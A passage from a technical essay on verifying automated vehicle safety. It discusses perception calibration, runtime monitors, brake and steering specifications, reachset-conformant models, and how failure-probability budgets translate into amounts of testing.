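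Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject simulation as evidence about planning, and their argument also bears on their footnote. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving policy. A new policy may, once in 10⁸ cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator does not model that confusion, it will miss these crashes, however accurate it was for the old policy. Similarly, recordings that are adequate for one planner may lack views that the vehicle would meet under another. The argument is weaker for sensing, though, because engineers can use geometry and optics to calculate the view from a new position, whereas they can't calculate people's reactions that way.

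They also hold that developers can't validate planning offline, meaning that offline tests can't show whether a planner causes accidents among people who react to it. This is consistent with the claim that engineers can check much of M1 in open loop, because the proof and M2, not M1, address that question.

### A robot among chairs

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a robot's own movement changes what it sees. A four-legged robot had to walk to a goal about seven metres away in a room with chairs. A neural network called 3DETR drew boxes around the chairs it detected in the depth data, and a planner kept the robot out of the boxes and out of areas it had not yet seen. The network's boxes were often too small or in the wrong place, so the researchers enlarged them by a fixed margin. They chose the margin with conformal prediction, a statistical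 method that sets a threshold from a sample of past errors.

For calibration, they generated 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each and placed the robot at the same 2,000 positions in every room. For each room, they calculated the smallest margin at which the boxes covered all the visible parts of the chairs from every position. They sorted the 400 margins from smallest to largest. If a new room comes from the same source, its margin is equally likely to fall anywhere in this order, so it has at least an 85% chance of being no larger than the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up). The researchers used a slightly stricter threshold so that, with 99% confidence, the 85% would hold for the particular 400 rooms they had drawn. The resulting margin was 0.75 metres.

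For comparison, they calibrated a second version to limit the misdetection rate averaged over rooms and positions, also to 15%. Its margin was only 0.05 metres. They ran both versions in 100 new simulated rooms with two planner settings. The planner chose where to go next by adding the cost of reaching a point to the estimated cost of getting from there to the goal. The second setting gave ten times as much weight to the remaining cost.

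| Calibration | Weight on remaining cost | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% | 2.09 |
| Average over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% | 2.72 |
| Every position | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| Every position | 10 | 2% | 0% | 2.04 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the positions the robot visited and the calibration positions. It is zero if the two are distributed identically and grows as they differ more.

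The version calibrated on averages was far from meeting its 15% target under both settings. Changing one number in the planner, without touching perception, cut its collisions from 14% to 2% while misdetections rose, so judging perception by collisions would have wrongly suggested that it had improved. The version calibrated on every position had almost no misdetections, although its shift under the second setting was about the same as the other version's under the first (2.04 against 2.09). So the larger margin, rather than a route that happened to stay close to the calibration positions, protected the robot.

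However, distribution shift probably doesn't explain all of the 54%. The average calibration limits the share of positions with a misdetection, but the test counted a run as a failure if a misdetection occurred at any point. If a robot has a 15% chance of a misdetection at each of ten independent views, it has an 80% chance of at least one, even with no shift. The problem is worse here because the robot's map permanently keeps any area it has once classified as free. The rise from 54% to 64% is a cleaner test of shift because only the planner changed, but with 100 rooms per setting, the rise could be due to chance. The turns that Gao and colleagues studied are stronger evidence, and they come from driving.

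Dixit and colleagues also note that correcting for distribution shift can cause more shift. If engineers use data collected with one version of the perception system to enlarge its bounding boxes, the robot takes different routes, and the data no longer represent what it sees. A margin that covers every position avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the route. In a real room, with 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs, the robot using such a margin was safe in 90% of runs. The robot calibrated on averages misdetected a chair in every run and hit one in half of them.

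The guarantee makes the robot cautious. With a margin of about 0.7 metres on each side, a 1.8-metre gap between chairs shrinks to 0.4 metres. The software recovers some of this space by marking an area as occupied only if the boxes from every view so far cover it. This works for chairs because they stay still, but not for pedestrians. A car with the same margin would treat someone standing half a metre outside its lane as standing in it. The guarantee holds only for rooms like the calibration rooms, and 400 of them can't support a promised failure rate below about one in 401.

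For a car, "every position" would be an enormous set, but engineers can exclude any situation the proof rules out, such as travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian is ten metres ahead in the car's path. They still have to cover all the distances, speeds, angles and decelerations the proof permits, including those no human driver would choose.

### Error rates for each state and condition

Another way to handle distribution shift is to use recordings to estimate how often perception fails in each state, such as each range of distances, instead of averaging over situations. Engineers then calculate how often a given planner reaches each state. When the planner changes, they only need to repeat the calculation.

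*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA. The car approached a stationary red Toyota Prius, which a neural network, YOLO11, had to detect. The researchers first drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, without braking, and collected 181,000 images with known distances. They grouped the images by distance, for example into five-metre bins, and calculated how often the network detected the Prius in each bin.

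To make the estimates more cautious, they then replaced each detection rate with a confidence interval, because a finite sample gives only an approximate rate. They also widened each interval by how much the detection probability changes between the near and far ends of the bin, which they estimated by fitting a smooth curve to all the data. Finally, they combined the intervals with a model of the braking system and used a program called PRISM to calculate the lowest and highest possible probability of stopping in time.

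The test ran the actual closed loop in the simulator, with the car starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The calculated range contained the measured safety probability for every bin width tried. Without the widening, it did so only for narrow bins, and with plain detection rates it never did. So, at least in this simple scene, the range calculated from recordings at a steady 6 m/s correctly bounded the probability of braking safely from 20 m/s.

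The method assumes that the state includes everything that affects perception. The bins distinguish only distance, so this assumption would fail if the network did worse while the car's nose dipped. The model also treats misses in successive images as independent once the distance is known. Suppose the network detects cars in 50% of images on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 0.1%. If the network always recognises half of all cars and never recognises the others, the chance is 50%. Testing with a single Prius can't reveal this difference.

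Adding variables to the state quickly reduces the number of images in each bin. With 181,000 images and 42 distance bins, each bin has about 4,300 images, so the 95% interval for a detection rate near 50% is about ±1.5 percentage points. If engineers also distinguish ten sideways positions and ten headings, each bin has about 43 images, and the interval grows to about ±15 points. The resulting bounds on safety may be too wide to use. The researchers also have no proof that their fitted curve captures all the variation within a bin.

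A car doesn't control the weather or light, and an average over these conditions can overstate or understate how well its perception works in any one of them. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. For each lighting condition, the researchers tabulated how often the network gave each estimate in each true state. They then combined each table with a model of the steering to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 time steps.

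| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

These figures assume that the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The single table overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. Using one table is equivalent to redrawing the light at random at every time step, but a taxiway that is dark now will still be dark a second later. Similarly, a car that passes its replay tests on a mixture of day and night recordings could violate M3 far too often on every night drive.

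The same approach can predict behaviour on routes that nobody has driven. Watson and colleagues also modelled a small racing car, analysing left turns, right turns and straights separately and then joining them into tracks. Four right turns in a row had a failure probability of up to 6.9%, and four left turns up to 33.8%. If the order isn't known in advance, the method can still bound the risk, provided every segment leaves the car in a state from which the next one is equally safe. With a risk of at most 1% per segment, ten segments in any order have a risk of at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. But engineers need recordings for every combination of state and condition, and the model will have no table for a condition that nobody thought to list, such as low sun on a wet road.

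Engineers therefore need a way to find out whether old error tables still apply somewhere new. Peper and colleagues developed a method for this and tested it on a navigation task. On new data from the original environment, its confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where the position estimates had a constant added error, it was zero. These were large changes that cut the success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. The researchers left out smaller changes because they couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the model, so the test doesn't show how well the method recognises a slight shift. The reported confidence is the median over all states, so it could be 70% even if the model were wrong in a tenth of them. For a car, those might be the states in the last 15 metres before a pedestrian.

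### Monitoring assumptions on the road

Engineers can leave some assumptions to be checked during a drive by monitors that detect violations, as Strauss and Mitsch did. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes turning the assumptions in contracts and the conditions that define the ODD into such monitors. M2 would be easy to convert because the monitor only has to compare the estimated v_p with the limit.

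However, such a monitor often acts too late to help. In the example of the running woman, the collision is unavoidable from the moment she sets off, so noticing her speed a tenth of a second later can't prevent it. The monitor can still count violations. Across many cars, the counts would show how often people break M2 and on which streets, and engineers could then lower the speed there or widen the limit. Some assumptions fail more slowly, because dusk, rain and dirt on a lens develop over minutes, which gives the car time to slow down or leave the ODD in a controlled way.

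The monitor also depends on sensors that may be failing. If SENSE misses the woman completely, there is no estimated v_p to compare. The car has no reference data while driving, so it cannot evaluate M3, and perception monitors must rely on indirect signs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns readable rules for recognising conditions in which a perception component is untrustworthy. Its classifications are often less than 100% accurate. A monitor that catches 95% of bad conditions reduces undetected ones by a factor of 20, but engineers have to measure that 95% on data that include the bad conditions, so the measurement depends on what the recordings cover.

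For end-to-end driving systems, even writing the rule is difficult. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that monitors need formal specifications, and that there is no settled way to write them for learned internal signals. It proposes rules based on how close these signals are to each other, but signals can be close even when the scenes differ in a way that matters, such as when only one has a pedestrian in it.

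### When recordings go out of date

Krook and colleagues claim that recordings remain relevant after other components change. This is true of each individual result, but the collection as a whole may no longer represent what the car will meet. This is harder to judge when the recordings are collected before the rest of the vehicle exists, because the finished car's driving style isn't yet known and a human usually drives the recording vehicle.

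| What changes | Do the old recordings still work? |
|---|---|
| SENSE software, with the same sensors | Yes, after a new replay |
| Brake controller, with similar driving | Yes, if the car's nose dips about as much as before |
| Planner that brakes harder or passes closer to parked cars | For the situations they contain, but they may lack new ones |
| Camera model, or the camera's height or angle | Mostly not, because the signals differ from the start |
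| Roads, weather or speeds in the ODD | For the old conditions only, and engineers must check M2 again |

The mismatch is clearest when a vehicle gets a new camera. Its images differ from the recordings in sharpness, noise and colour, and if it is mounted higher, it sees over different obstacles. Engineers can imitate a small change of angle, such as when the vehicle's nose dips, by shifting the recorded images. But a camera in a new position may see things the recordings don't show, like the pedestrian behind the van. Moving a camera can therefore require more new recording than rewriting the planner.

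Engineers can find gaps in the recorded data for a new driving style before they record any new drives. They run the new PLAN in a simple simulation of the car's motion, which needs no images, and log its speed, distance to pedestrians, sideways position, heading and deceleration. They then look for combinations that no recording comes close to. If the new planner often brakes at 4 m/s² with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and nobody in the archive braked harder than 2 m/s² at that distance, they know which drives to add. The simulation needs an assumption about how pedestrians behave. M2 provides one, but it limits only their speed and does not specify how often they step out.

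## Testing braking and steering against their specifications

Like M1, M4 is a single inequality. It allows the car's acceleration to exceed PLAN's request by at most δ. The log of any drive can contain both values, but replaying it can't establish whether a new brake controller meets M4, because the log only records how the car responded to the original controller. Suppose a log records the car at 50 km/h with a request of −4 m/s². The brake controller applied 27 bar of pressure, and the car slowed at 3.7 m/s². If engineers feed the same request to a new controller and it applies 30 bar, the log has no record of how the car would have slowed at that pressure. The mismatch between the replay and the road grows with each cycle, because the controller adjusts the pressure to the deceleration it measures. That deceleration stays at 3.7 m/s² during the replay, so the controller may keep raising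 the pressure to correct a shortfall that would have disappeared on the road.

Logs do help if ACT has not changed since the drive. Engineers can then read the request and the achieved acceleration from the log and check M4 at every moment, whichever versions of SENSE and PLAN were running. The logs also stay valid when PLAN changes, but a PLAN that brakes harder will make requests that the old logs don't contain.

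### The vehicle loop and the traffic loop

Krook and colleagues require closed-loop tests for ACT, but engineers only have to close the loop through the vehicle and the road, not the one through traffic. A pedestrian who steps out because the car slows down changes what PLAN requests next, but not how the car responds to a given request.

The most direct way to close only the vehicle loop is to send scripted requests to a real car on an empty track. On a hardware test bench, only part of the car is real. *DNN Koopman-Based Deviation Compensation for UGV Path Tracking Control* (2026) describes a bench on which a motor turns a physical steering system while a computer simulates the vehicle. The measured steering movement goes into the simulation, and the simulated vehicle's motion goes back to the controller. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development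 of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes a bench with a real brake disc, pads and hydraulic unit. A machine spun the disc with the inertia that one front brake of an electric car has to slow down. Such a bench makes it easy to heat, wet or corrode the disc, but without a tyre on a road it can't show how much deceleration the braking torque would produce.

### A test for M4

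The bench of Lützow and colleagues also reveals a problem with M4 itself. Its hydraulic unit has a dead time of 0.14 seconds between a command and any change in pressure. If PLAN's request drops from 0 to −8 m/s², the car is still rolling freely a tenth of a second later, although M4 with δ at 1 m/s² already demands a deceleration of at least 7 m/s². Read literally, M4 fails in every emergency stop. It needs a permitted delay d:

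a(t) ≤ (highest a_req between t − d and t) + δ

The proof then has to include the distance the car covers during the delay. At 70 km/h, 0.14 seconds adds 2.7 metres, almost as much as the 3.4 metres that a δ of 1 m/s² adds. The pressure also takes time to build up, so d has to be longer than the dead time.

With this correction, the test is straightforward. A program replaces PLAN and requests braking, from gentle to full, at several starting speeds. Some requests should change suddenly and others gradually, and some should release the brakes and apply them again. The program should also request positive acceleration, because M4 forbids the car from speeding up much more than PLAN requested. Engineers log the achieved acceleration and check the inequality at each moment.

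Satellite positioning and accelerometers can both give inaccurate accelerations. *Accuracy Evaluation of a Lightweight Analytic Vehicle Dynamics Model for Maneuver Planning* (2024) reports tests of a car driven hard on a closed track and normally on public roads. The car's satellite positioning was accurate to centimetres and updated about ten times a second. If each position can be wrong by one centimetre, an acceleration calculated from three successive positions can be wrong by 4 m/s², four times δ. With positions half a second apart, the possible error falls to 0.16 m/s², but the calculation then smooths over the period when brake pressure is building. An accelerometer reacts faster, but on a 5% downhill slope it overstates braking by about 0.5 m/s² unless engineers correct for the slope.

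The test also has to vary the conditions. The table shows how a car that brakes at exactly 8 m/s² on a level, dry, straight road performs under other conditions if the brake pressure stays the same. M4 with δ at 1 m/s² requires a deceleration of at least 7 m/s².

| Condition | Deceleration | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more mass | 7.3 m/s² | Holds |
| 5% downhill slope | 7.5 m/s² | Holds |
| Both together | 6.8 m/s² | Violated |
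| Bend with 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration | 6.9 m/s² | Violated |
| Wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 | 4.9 m/s² | Violated |

The vehicle passes with the load or the slope alone but fails with both, so testing one condition at a time isn't enough. A good controller can compensate for both by raising the brake pressure if the tyres have grip to spare. In *Investigating Functional Redundancies in the Context of Vehicle Automation* (2018), a simulated vehicle with 10% more mass and a centre of gravity 20 centimetres further back followed its path about as well as before. More pressure can't help in the last two rows, because the bend uses part of the tyres' grip (here 8 m/s² in all directions combined) and the wet road provides too little.

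Lützow and colleagues count 96 combinations for a coarse division of four factors: the temperature and surface of the brake while it was run in, and the temperature and surface when it was used. Each choice of hydraulic unit or caliper multiplies that number.

### Reachset conformance

One way to avoid a separate model for each combination is to measure how far the car deviates under varied conditions and build a single model that allows for all of it. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, set out what such a model must satisfy. A test case m fixes a starting state and a sequence of commands. The reachable set Y_k is the set of all outputs that are possible at time step k, given every permitted disturbance. The model is reachset-conformant if, for every test case and every time step,

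Y_k(real vehicle) ⊆ Y_k(model)

where ⊆ means that the set on the left lies inside the set on the right. Safety properties then carry over from the model to the vehicle. Suppose the model allows a car at 70 km/h to brake at anything from 7 to 8.5 m/s². It stops after between 22 and 27 metres, so no behaviour of the model reaches a pedestrian 28 metres ahead. If all the real car's behaviours lie inside the model's range, the real car doesn't reach her either. M4 is a model of this kind with a very simple set. For a request of −8 m/s², it contains every acceleration up to −7.

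Nobody can measure everything a real car might do, so engineers check that each measured output lies inside the set of outputs the model allows. This shows conformance only for the recorded cases. Lützow and Althoff choose the smallest disturbances for which the model's sets contain all the recorded measurements, then test the resulting model on new ones.

They tried this on EDGAR, an automated research car, with 84 short test cases for fitting and 304 for checking. The sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements when the researchers knew the car's dimensions, and 93.6% when they also estimated the dimensions from the data. Each of the 304 cases had ten time steps, so the 1.1% outside the sets is about 33 measurements. These could come from as few as four cases or as many as 33, so engineers need the count per case, as with SENSE. Tripling the fitted disturbances brought every measurement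 inside, but the original model already allowed for errors of 2.8 metres in one measured position coordinate, so the tripled one allows for about 8.5 metres. A proof that has to allow for such errors would permit very little driving. The researchers attributed the large factor to outliers in the measurements. Their model also took the car's acceleration as an input, so the experiment tested how the car moves but not whether its brakes deliver what PLAN requests.

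The brake bench comes closer to M4. Lützow and colleagues recorded eight stops from 100 km/h, all with the same command of 54 bar, after different combinations of heat, water and corrosion. They fitted a model to six of the stops, and its sets also contained the other two. This is encouraging, but the two held-out stops were dry ones with moderate temperatures, while the wet and corroded cases were among the six used for fitting. The statistical guarantee is weak too. On average, the probability that the model contains a new case is at least

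1 − p / (n + 1)

where p is the number of fitted tolerances and n the number of test cases. With six of each, that is 14%. The researchers say that a useful guarantee would need many more cases and varied commands.

The researchers then doubled one of the gains in the pressure controller and recorded a ninth stop. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed, so the model no longer fitted the brakes. This particular change would not violate M4, which lets a car brake sooner than requested. They enlarged the model's disturbances until its sets contained the new stop, without repeating the other tests. Because they used that stop for the update, they can't also use it to check the updated model.

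Lützow and colleagues also prove that conformant models stay conformant when engineers connect them in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, provided each input in the loop depends only on earlier outputs. Results like this allow engineers to test parts separately before connecting them in a loop. But this result assumes conformance for every command the connected system can produce, and the bench data contain only one command.

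Connecting models also needs care because reachset conformance compares each moment separately. Suppose a model's acceleration error alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 m/s², starting with either, while the real brakes are always 0.5 m/s² too weak. Every measured acceleration lies inside the model's set, but after four seconds the real car is 2 m/s faster than requested, while the model predicts almost no difference. When engineers pass the error on to the next model, they therefore have to let it take any permitted value at every moment. M4 already does this, since the proof covers every sequence of errors up to δ.

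Trace conformance is a stricter alternative that requires the model to be able to reproduce each measured sequence as a whole. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compared the two on a simulated pendulum. Models fitted moment by moment predicted sets that contained all the outputs in 99% of new runs, but they could not reproduce any of those runs as a sequence.

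### Steering errors when actuators fail

M4 covers only speeding up and slowing down. Steering needs a similar tolerance for how far the car may stray sideways from its planned path, because a car that can be 20 centimetres off course has to treat its path as 20 centimetres wider on each side. A fixed tolerance works badly if parts of the steering can fail, because it has to be large enough for the worst fault and is then far too large when the steering is working normally.

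In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024) made the tolerance depend on the manoeuvre and the fault. They simulated a research vehicle that can drive, brake and steer each wheel separately, so its controller can use the other wheels to partly compensate for a fault at one. They ran 20,000 lane changes, combining 50 sections of a real ring road in Braunschweig, 20 sets of speeds and acceleration limits, and 20 sets of faults. The faults reduced the steering angle, steering speed or torque available at individual wheels. The car's largest sideways deviation in a run ranged from 1.5 centimetres to 1.79 metres. The planned paths were fixed in advance and there was no traffic, so the test closed the vehicle loop but left the traffic loop open.

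A neural network trained on 16,000 of the runs predicts a lower and an upper limit for the largest deviation. The researchers adjusted these limits on another 2,000 runs with conformal prediction, the method Dixit and colleagues used for their robot's safety margin. In the remaining runs, the largest deviation fell within the 95% limits 93.7% of the time and within the 99% limits 99.1% of the time.

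Requiring greater confidence makes the car more cautious. In one example, the car had 41 centimetres to spare on each side. With one set of faults and an acceleration limit of 3 m/s², it strayed by 19 centimetres. The upper limit on how far it would stray was 24 centimetres at 95% confidence and 53 at 99%, so a planner using the 99% limit would have ruled out a lane change that would have succeeded.

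The percentages are averages over all the runs, so predictions for particular faults can still be poor. Schubert and colleagues list 30 examples, covering six actuator conditions (one without faults) at five acceleration limits. The 95% limit was too low in three of them, all from the same two sets of faults. In one, the predicted limit was 3 centimetres and the car strayed by 10 centimetres. A car with one of those faults keeps it until someone repairs it, so the average over all faults is the wrong figure for that car. The simulations also covered only lane changes to the left, on a road with a friction coefficient of 1. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is useful only if the data represent the real vehicle.

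### Choosing the requests

Scripted tests depend on how well their designers choose the conditions to test. In UNICARagil, a German research project that built automated vehicles from separately approved modules, engineers tested the trajectory controller, which makes the car follow a planned path. Experts had expected high lateral acceleration, the sideways acceleration in a bend, to be the hardest challenge, so the engineers had the simulated car drive circles of different radii. However, the largest error came at the entrance to the circle, where the car went from a straight line into the bend. Yaw acceleration, which measures how quickly the car's rate of turning changes, mattered most.

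A car driving at 36 km/h around a circle with a radius of 20 metres has a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² and turns at 0.5 radians (about 29°) per second. Its yaw acceleration is 0.25 rad/s² if it takes two seconds to reach that rate of turning, and four times as high if it takes half a second. A test plan that lists only lateral acceleration doesn't distinguish these cases, and one that starts measuring after the car has settled into the circle misses the entry into the turn, which is the hardest part.

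This finding comes from one controller in simulation, but measurements on a real car are consistent with it. In *Path Tracking of Highly Dynamic Autonomous Vehicle Trajectories via Iterative Learning Control* (2019), a car followed its path closely at low accelerations, but near the limits of the tyres' grip the error jumped for short periods while the tyre forces were changing. So lateral acceleration matters as well, and the hardest request to follow is probably a sudden change when the tyres have little grip left.

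In a braking test, the difficult requests are those that change quickly. A script that requests full braking until the car stops tests the build-up of pressure only once, and the rest of the stop is easier. On the brake bench, the new controller setting made a difference only during the build-up. Before settling on a test plan, engineers can look for such weak points by varying one property of the requests at a time and measuring how much the error changes. Testing only the most extreme requests can miss larger errors, because errors don't always grow with difficulty. In the lane-change simulations, the controller sometimes did worse on a slightly easier manoeuvre because its calculation settled on a poorer solution.

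Although the test contains no traffic, traffic scenes can suggest which requests to test. Confusing lane markings are a problem for SENSE and PLAN, but they reach ACT as a sudden change in the requested path. Spray from a lorry shortens the distance at which SENSE detects people, so PLAN may have to request late, hard braking on a wet road. A test plan that varies the requests and the road surface independently may rarely combine hard braking with a wet road, although the two occur together in traffic.

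Deliberately difficult tests are good for finding violations but poor for estimating how often they happen. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff note that their probability bounds apply only to the distribution the tests came from. If engineers design the tests, the bounds apply to that mixture of tests, not to ordinary driving. To estimate a violation probability on the road, engineers also need a sample of the requests that PLAN makes, which depend on traffic. They can log these requests during road driving or in a simulation with other road users, then play them to the real brakes on an empty track.

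### Requests within range and known grip

M4 applies only if the request lies between a_min and a_max, so PLAN must keep its requests within those limits. If a_min is a fixed number, engineers can check in open loop that PLAN does so.

But a car can't always brake at the same rate. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the tyres can deliver at most about 4.9 m/s². If engineers keep a_min at −8 m/s², ACT violates M4 whenever PLAN requests full braking there. If they define a_min as whatever the road allows at that moment, M4 can hold everywhere, but PLAN then needs the current value. In the earlier example at 70 km/h, PLAN waits to brake until the pedestrian may be only 27 metres away. A car that brakes at 4.9 m/s² from that point hits her at about 38 km/h. Under the second definition, ACT has met its specification, so the fault lies with PLAN or with whichever component supplied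 its value for the available braking.

The proofs by Selvaraj and colleagues hold for every positive value of full braking, but the controller in the car has to use a particular number, and that number must not be higher than the road allows. The design therefore also needs an estimate of how much braking the road allows, with its own specification that limits overestimates. Grip is hard to estimate from ordinary driving, because braking at 2 m/s² shows only that the road allows at least 2 m/s².

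Without a reliable estimate of grip, engineers can restrict the ODD to dry roads, which requires the car to recognise wet ones, or assume poor grip everywhere. If PLAN uses a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the braking distance at 70 km/h rises from 27 to 47 metres. The car then has to detect pedestrians from much further away or drive more slowly, even on dry roads.

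## Failure probabilities and the amount of testing

In the safety case, each component gets a share of the permitted failure probability, and engineers have to test enough encounters to support that share. Whether this takes less work than testing the whole vehicle depends on the numbers, and the results are mixed for those that Krook and colleagues use.

### Showing safety by driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the best-known argument against relying on test drives alone. They put the probability of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume that the public will accept automated cars only if they are a thousand times safer, which means a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating that rate takes on the order of 10⁹ hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour that is 30 billion miles, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. Engineers would have to repeat the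 driving after changing even a single line of the planning software, because recordings of earlier drives can't show how people would react to a new driving style.

Even 10⁹ hours is too few for a confident claim. If the probability of a fatal accident is p per hour, a car drives n hours without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below p need this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

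n ≈ 3 / p

A car whose true fatality rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 37% chance of completing 10⁹ hours without a fatality, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a fatality.

The thousandfold improvement is a choice, and a more recent proposal is less strict. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the average time between failures to be at least as good as human statistics, and separately requires eliminating unreasonable risk. Testing against a limit of 10⁻⁶ fatal accidents per hour takes 3 million hours. A large fleet could drive that many hours once, but not after every software update.

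### From a proof to a probability

The proof of R1 shows that no impact occurs if M1 to M4 hold. It doesn't establish a rate, which a requirement such as "at most one impact in 100,000 hours" needs. Krook and colleagues therefore leave the rate out, assume a proof that the models exclude every impact, and reintroduce the rate afterwards. An impact can happen only in an encounter where reality departs from at least one of the models. If such departures occur in at most 1% of encounters, impacts occur in at most 1% of encounters.

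The 1% is exposure divided by the risk norm. Exposure is the average time between pedestrians appearing on the road, and the risk norm is the shortest average time between accidents of a given severity that the safety case accepts. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposed a maximum frequency for each class of harm, with a single limit for all causes combined, including software bugs, hardware faults and sensor limitations. Krook and colleagues set their norms for pedestrians by impact speed, which correlates strongly with injury, and refer to Swedish accident data and estimated driving hours.

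On an urban road at 50 km/h, the assumed exposure is 1,000 hours, so the car meets about 100 such pedestrians in 100,000 hours. The norm for impacts below 10 km/h is 100,000 hours, so the car may hit one of the 100. The same division gives the allowed impact probabilities for the other speeds and roads:

| Impact speed | Risk norm | Urban, 30 km/h (exposure 100 h) | Urban, 50 km/h (1,000 h) | Urban, 70 km/h (10,000 h) | Highway, 100 km/h (10⁷ h) |
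|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 10⁵ h | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | No limit |
| 10–20 km/h | 10⁶ h | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | No limit |
| 20–30 km/h | 10⁷ h | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | No limit |
| 30–40 km/h | 10⁸ h | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Above 40 km/h | 10⁹ h | Cannot occur | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The highway column allows higher failure probabilities because pedestrians are rare on highways. The exposure figures are assumptions, and Warg and colleagues warn against treating exposure as fixed, because the situations a vehicle meets depend on its own earlier decisions. If a new planner slows down so readily that people step out twice as often, the average time between encounters at 50 km/h falls to 500 hours and the allowed failure probability falls from 1% to 0.5%.

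Krook and colleagues then divide the 1% among SENSE, PLAN and ACT, choosing the shares arbitrarily but keeping their sum at or below 1%. A more careful split would also give M2 a share, for example 0.4% for SENSE, 0.3% for ACT, 0.1% for PLAN and 0.2% for M2.

Engineers can safely add the shares without evidence that the failures are independent. In 1,000 encounters, these shares permit 4 violations by SENSE, 3 by ACT, 1 by PLAN and 2 by pedestrians. If all of them happen in different encounters, the proof fails to cover 10 encounters, or 1%. If some happen in the same encounter, for example because heavy rain causes SENSE and ACT to fail together, the proof fails to cover fewer than 10. If the failures are fully independent, the exact figure is 0.9965%, so adding the shares overstates it only slightly.

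### How many encounters SENSE needs

The formula 3/p works for encounters as well as for hours. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of violating M3 is at most 0.4% per encounter, engineers need about 750 independent encounters without a violation. They need about 1,190 encounters if they see one violation and about 1,570 if they see two. These numbers assume that they decide before the test how many violations to tolerate.

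A test that permits no violations is hard to pass. A version of SENSE that violates M3 in 0.2% of encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 750 encounters without a violation. Developers therefore need either a much better SENSE or a longer test that permits some violations. Testing components separately also lowers the overall confidence. If engineers test three components at 95% confidence each, the chance that all three conclusions are sound may be only about 86%. Reaching 95% overall requires about 98.3% for each test, which raises the number of violation-free encounters SENSE needs from 750 to about 1,020.

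In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues point out that people easily misread a test passed at 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the sensor meets its target. Suppose that engineers test 100 sensor systems, of which 20 meet the target, and that the test rejects half of the good ones. Ten good systems pass, and so do four of the other 80, because 5% of those pass by luck. So four of the 14 approved systems, almost 30%, don't meet the target. Berk and colleagues prefer a Bayesian analysis, which treats the failure rate as uncertain and updates the estimate with test data.

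They also object to treating errors as independent. Counting by encounter only partly solves this, because the weather can change the error rate for hours, so errors in different encounters can be correlated too. Suppose the 750 encounters come from 15 drives with 50 encounters each, and on one drive in 50 the sun is so low that SENSE fails every time. The true violation probability is 2%, five times the limit, but there is a 74% chance that none of the 15 drives has low sun, in which case SENSE passes.

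The exposure figures raise a bigger difficulty because they include only pedestrians who appear on the road. If one appears every 1,000 hours, collecting 750 takes 750,000 hours. Testing the whole vehicle against the same norm would take 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 hours. If only these pedestrians counted, the component test would need two and a half times as much driving as the test it is supposed to replace, because SENSE may use only 40% of the allowance.

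Testing M3 saves time because it applies to everyone within range, including people who stay on the pavement, so engineers can check it whenever the car passes a pedestrian. At ten pedestrians an hour, 750 encounters take 75 hours. But this is valid only if SENSE does as well with people who step out as with everyone else. Suppose SENSE violates M3 in 0.1% of ordinary encounters but in 5% of those where someone steps into the road from between parked cars. The recordings would contain almost no encounters of that kind, so SENSE would probably look four times better than required, even though it would be more than twelve times worse than required for the people who matter to the safety case. Engineers can reduce this risk by staging crossings on a track or searching large archives for real ones, and then testing SENSE on those separately.

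### Severe impacts

The 1% allowance covers only impacts below 10 km/h. Krook and colleagues state that the argument for the other speed ranges has the same structure, so the same proof must also support much smaller probabilities. For impacts above 40 km/h on the 50 km/h road, the allowance is one in a million.

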